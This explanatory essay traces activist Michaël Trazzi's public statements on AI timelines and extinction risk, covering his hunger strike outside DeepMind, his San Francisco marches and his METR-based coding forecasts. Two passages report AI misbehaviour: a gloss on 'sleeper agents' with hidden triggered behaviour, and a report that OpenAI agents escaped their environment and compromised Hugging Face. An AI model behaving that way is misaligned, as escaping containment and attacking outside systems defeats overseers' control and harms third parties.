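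Near the end, Trazzi read out audience questions, the most popular of which was about Bach's median date for AGI. Bach said he had no good timeline and that AGI could arrive any day or take 80 years, but he leaned towards the next few years. Asked for his p(doom), he said it was one on a long enough timescale. When Trazzi narrowed the question to a hundred years, Bach doubted this made a difference, since even in the best case humanity would gradually evolve into something that people today wouldn't recognise or care about. Trazzi did not answer either question himself.

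### No overall figure

No standing p(doom) from Trazzi has turned up from before September 2025. The 22% in the diagram that Young shared is Paul Christiano's.

Trazzi might have given another estimate in a 2024 conversation with a friend, The Inside View's *Emil Wallner on Sora, Generative AI Startups and AI optimism*. Wallner co-founded a company that uses AI to colour black-and-white photographs, and he favoured open source and faster progress. The two had been talking every day about Sora, OpenAI's new video generator, so Trazzi decided to record a conversation and then confront him about AI risk. After an hour they "flipped" the interview. The episode's outline lists a monologue about "living in parallel universes", the argument that pushing technology forward accelerates races and increases risk, and what Trazzi would do as chief executive of OpenAI. It also lists evidence for a break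 on AI progress, including Sora and "sleeper agents" (models that behave well until a trigger sets off hidden bad behaviour), and, near the end, "michael's update as a friend". No heading contains a probability of catastrophe or a date for AGI, though he may have mentioned one in passing.

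## What has he said about timing and danger since he began protesting?

Since he started protesting, Trazzi has publicly worked out two dates, January 2028 and April 2029, for when AI could do a month of programming work. That is well short of AGI, and both dates assume that a trend continues. He has talked about the danger much more often, but no estimate from these years of the probability of catastrophe has been found.

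### The hunger strike

Trazzi began his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office around 5 September 2025. In his opening statement, which Remmelt reproduced, he asked Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, to commit publicly to a conditional pause, meaning that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models (the most capable ones) if all the other major AI companies agreed to stop too.

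For most of the warning he cited "experts", who he said had warned that the race to AGI put everyone's lives at risk. He added in his own voice that the race "threatens human extinction", but did not say how likely that was or when it might happen.

Trazzi may have taken the word "emergency" from Guido Reichstadter, another activist. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), Reichstadter began fasting outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September and posted two days later that "we are in an emergency". Trazzi used the same words a couple of days after that and said he was there in support of Reichstadter, so he was probably expressing solidarity as well as his own view of the situation.

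He fasted for about six days. On Thursday 11 September he announced that he had fainted and was stopping on the advice of two doctors. Denys Sheremet, who had joined him, continued the fast.

It's tempting to take a hunger strike as evidence of a very high p(doom), but it doesn't have to be. Suppose a man thinks his fast has a one in 10,000 chance of killing him and will reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, he expects to save eight lives at a cost of 0.0001. He could reasonably accept that trade whether he put the total risk at 2% or at 90%. (These numbers are invented, and Trazzi gave none.)

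### What he told Business Insider

In the Business Insider essay, Trazzi wrote that he didn't consider the AI of 2019 particularly dangerous, but he thought that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the newest models from OpenAI and Google, were approaching AGI. He thought the real danger would begin when AI automated its own research.

The word "approaching" is vague about timing, and an editor may have influenced the wording. Someone could have described those models that way whether they expected AGI in 2027 or in 2035. The remark about 2019 doesn't help much either, because it concerns the systems that existed then, and Trazzi had been simulating the dangers of more advanced ones since 2018.

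He was much clearer about the mechanism, which extends the feedback loop from his Copilot essay. In that essay, takeoff began when AI tools made developers much more productive. In 2025 he placed the danger later, when AI does the research itself. An AI could reach that point before it met his definition of AGI, since a system that can design better language models may still be unable to do many other paid jobs. So even if he had given a median date for AGI, readers wouldn't necessarily have known when he expected the danger to start.

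He described the same mechanism six months later, at a march in March 2026. Futurism quoted him telling local reporters that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself "could be a danger to the human race, especially human extinction". He added that the heads of the AI companies also said the risk was real. The wording of a spoken answer isn't good evidence that his estimate had fallen, even though "could be" is weaker than "threatens".

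On probability, he neither repeated nor revised the odds he had given Joscha Bach in 2023. The closest he came was a forum comment, apparently from the autumn of 2025, that divided people who worry about AI risk into groups. One group thinks stopping the race is nearly impossible, so it tries to make superintelligence safe. Another thinks building superintelligence safely is "nearly impossible" under current race dynamics, so it tries to stop the race. A third is deeply uncertain about both and wants each strategy to have enough resources.

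His protests fit the second group best, though he was describing other people's disagreements and didn't place himself in any group. If he belongs in the second group, he puts the chance of a safe outcome from an unchecked race very low, much as he did with Bach. But somebody in the third group might also organise a march if they thought too few people were working on stopping the race.

### "Vibe-protesting"

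Mikhail Samin, who is also worried about AI risk, criticised both hunger strikes while they were under way. He wrote that the strikers were "vibe-protesting", by which he meant that they felt awful people were about to kill everyone, felt powerless, and had grabbed at something that seemed to have a chance of helping. He doubted that AI companies would give in to a small number of outsiders, and asked people to think about their theory of change for more than five minutes before risking their lives.

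If Samin was right, the strike wasn't based on a considered estimate of the danger. Trazzi replied that he had thought "quite a lot" about why the strike would do good and that he didn't feel powerless. He also said that he had never called anyone awful, and that Hassabis could reasonably accept his demand, given what Hassabis had already said about safety. He was defending his tactics, and since Samin hadn't argued that the danger was small, Trazzi had no need to say how large he thought it was.

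Samin then objected to the demand itself. He wrote that the other companies would almost certainly never all agree to stop unless the US government made them, and suggested asking Hassabis to call for the government to do so. He also invited Trazzi to predict the strike's effects in advance. Trazzi doesn't seem to have posted any predictions, though he had offered to revisit the question at the end of the year.

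Trazzi released his documentary on 8 January 2026 and called it the best follow-up he could give Samin. He recalled having been "pretty confident" that the strike would turn out net positive, and cited press coverage and support from DeepMind employees as evidence of its impact. He gave no estimate of the risk from AI when he announced the film.

In another forum comment from around the same time, Trazzi was unsure whether AI researchers would come to recognise the danger. He quoted Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who had noticed that many people in the technology industry found an intelligence explosion more plausible than they had six months earlier. Painter hadn't heard much about this changing their minds on safety research. Many of them used to say that models didn't speed up their own work much, as though they would start worrying once that changed.

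### Superhuman coders by the end of 2026?

Trazzi's most specific remarks about timing come from *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, which he posted on 27 December 2025. He began with Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had suddenly changed his mind about AI coding tools. In an interview released in October, Karpathy had called coding agents' work "slop" and said he preferred autocomplete for most things. In December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and that he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to use the available tools properly. Trazzi guessed that the combination of Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier, had changed Karpathy's mind.

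He borrowed the word "overhang" from Andy Jones, who had asked in 2020 whether companies could quickly build far larger versions of GPT-3. In Trazzi's coding overhang, the tools already allow improvements of around ten times, but programmers are still learning how to get them. One reader agreed, saying that simply telling Claude Code to review its own work had made the results noticeably better.

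An overhang like this lasts only until programmers catch up. After that, further gains have to come from better models. The overhang interested Trazzi because AI lab staff were among the first to catch up and could use the gain to build those better models sooner. He thought this loop was tightening but said AI wasn't yet improving itself autonomously, so by the standard of his Business Insider essay, the real danger had not begun.

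He ended by asking in what worlds we would *not* get "Superhuman Coders by the end of 2026". Taken alone, the question suggests that he thought they would probably arrive by then. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that we wouldn't get them if the trend in METR's time horizons continued at about its 2025 slope. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. Opus 4.5's was about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability.

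Trazzi did the calculation and added a correction to his post. If the horizon doubles every D months, the wait is

months needed = D × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

A working month is about 160 hours, roughly five doublings from where Opus 4.5 stood. At 80% reliability the horizon was much shorter, and he counted about eight doublings. With a doubling time of five months, he got January 2028 and April 2029. Other doubling times move the dates a lot:

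| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% reliability | Month-long tasks at 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | March 2027 | December 2027 |
| 5 months (Trazzi's assumption) | January 2028 | April 2029 |
| 8 months | April 2029 | April 2031 |

The horizon would have had to double every six weeks to reach the 80% target by the end of 2026. Assuming progress stayed on trend, his correction moved the date by more than two years. On the same trend, models in December 2026 should complete tasks of about 25 hours half the time.

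Trazzi had also suggested that the horizon might be growing faster than exponentially. A commenter on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* had an AI model run a statistical test on METR's data. The test found one significant change, from doubling about every eight months to about every five, starting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no further acceleration. This supports the five-month doubling time Trazzi used, though a recent acceleration would be hard to detect with so few models in the data.

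As Trazzi understood Kokotajlo's definition, a superhuman coder had to have a long horizon and also be 30 times cheaper and faster than a human. He thought cost and speed probably wouldn't be much of an obstacle by mid-2029. He said a lab might stage a demonstration by the end of 2026 by spending heavily on computing for each task, but he expected that to exceed the cost limit.

His readers disagreed about whether superhuman coders had already arrived. One thought Claude Code was already superhuman at pure coding, arguing that METR's tests partly measure the ability to design software because they put a model into an unfamiliar codebase without help. Another had just watched Claude Code leave out a change from its own plan, and thought superhuman coders were still some way off. One of them also pointed out that nobody calls an IDE (the program in which developers write code) a better coder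 than a person, even though it can make large automatic changes faster.

These dates are Trazzi's own, and he meant them as claims about the real future. But he didn't say how likely the trend was to hold, or how long he expected getting from superhuman coders to AGI would take.

### Questions for other forecasters

Trazzi later asked the AI Futures Project a series of questions about its newer model of AI progress, the successor to the one it had used for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. He noted that the new model gave more weight to diminishing returns and asked what data supported this.

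A standard way to write the assumption, leaving out refinements, is

growth rate of technology ∝ R × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI makes research effort grow along with technology, so that R is proportional to A^γ, the growth rate is proportional to A^(γ−β). Progress speeds up if γ is larger than β and slows down if γ is smaller. Readers of his Copilot essay had raised the same issue by asking whether each new version would take more work than the last. Trazzi asked why a β estimated from the past should still apply once AI was helping with the research.

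He also doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold labs back much, since a company like Anthropic could perhaps double the amount it gave to research within the year. That may well be true, but the loop needs repeated increases rather than a single doubling. He also suggested that researchers would develop better judgement faster because Claude Code let them run many more experiments, but quicker coding won't produce many more experiments if computing power is the bottleneck.

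The model treated research judgement as different in kind from coding ability, and Trazzi asked what exactly AI was supposed to be unable to do. He mentioned reports of a language model solving one of Paul Erdős's mathematical problems, and added "Not sure." In response to the argument that much AI-written code has little value, he said it could still be a real gain if it let researchers run experiments without a team of engineers.

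Each of these questions challenges an assumption that makes the forecast progress slower. This suggests Trazzi leaned towards faster progress than the model predicted, but he didn't give his own date.

### From chief executives to City Hall

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis answered a question about a conditional pause. Trazzi wrote that Hassabis had "finally agreed that he would pause if everyone else also paused". Stop The AI Race, the group through which Trazzi organises marches, wrote more cautiously on an event page that Hassabis had said he would "be open to" one. Neither account shows that the hunger strike influenced Hassabis.

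Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, announced three marches in San Francisco over the following months. He posted the last announcement on Tuesday 15 September for a march "this Thursday" (17 September).

| Date | Whom he addressed | Demand | Occasion he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Demis Hassabis | Say that DeepMind will halt if all the other major companies agree to | Experts' warnings, and support for Reichstadter |
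| 21 March 2026 | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Say whether they would stop if every other major lab credibly did | Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause from its safety policy |
| 11 July 2026 | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Commit to stopping if every other major company, and China, did | What executives said they "expect" is not a commitment |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors | Declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause in the city | Company heads had asked for government intervention, and Washington had not responded |

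People can support the conditional demand without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, as long as they think a coordinated stop would be better than a race. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, wrote that he joined in July because he admired the elegance of the demand, and that he would have stayed away from a march whose message was "AI BAD". Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from "random anti-data-center-type groups". A coalition this mixed has good reason not to advertise a single p(doom). Guests on the podcast Doom Debates often give their own, but its coverage doesn't seem to include one from Trazzi. Liron Shapira spent about six minutes of a question-and-answer episode on the March protest, and the episode's outline lists no forecast by Trazzi.

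The September demand was a bigger departure because it no longer depended on anyone else stopping. (Trazzi called for a "pause" in his summary and for "full pacing" further down, which could mean something milder.) If the city had somehow enforced it, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to stop work there while Google DeepMind continued in London and Chinese companies continued in China. In 2023 Trazzi had hoped that the leading companies would use their lead to make AI safe, and a pause in one city would use up some of that lead. The demand makes sense as a policy if he expected other governments to follow, or thought the danger so great that even a partial stop was worthwhile. It also makes sense as a way to pressure Washington, which is closer to how he presented it.

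He could have cited many recent events as reasons for changing his forecast. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) appeared six days before his announcement. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios described as making major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

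Trazzi mentioned none of this when he announced the march, and he gave no new date or probability. His stated reason was that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both called in the past week for the government to intervene in the pace of frontier AI, and it had not yet responded. Samin had told him a year earlier that only a government could make every company stop, and Trazzi was now asking one to act, though Samin had meant the federal government.
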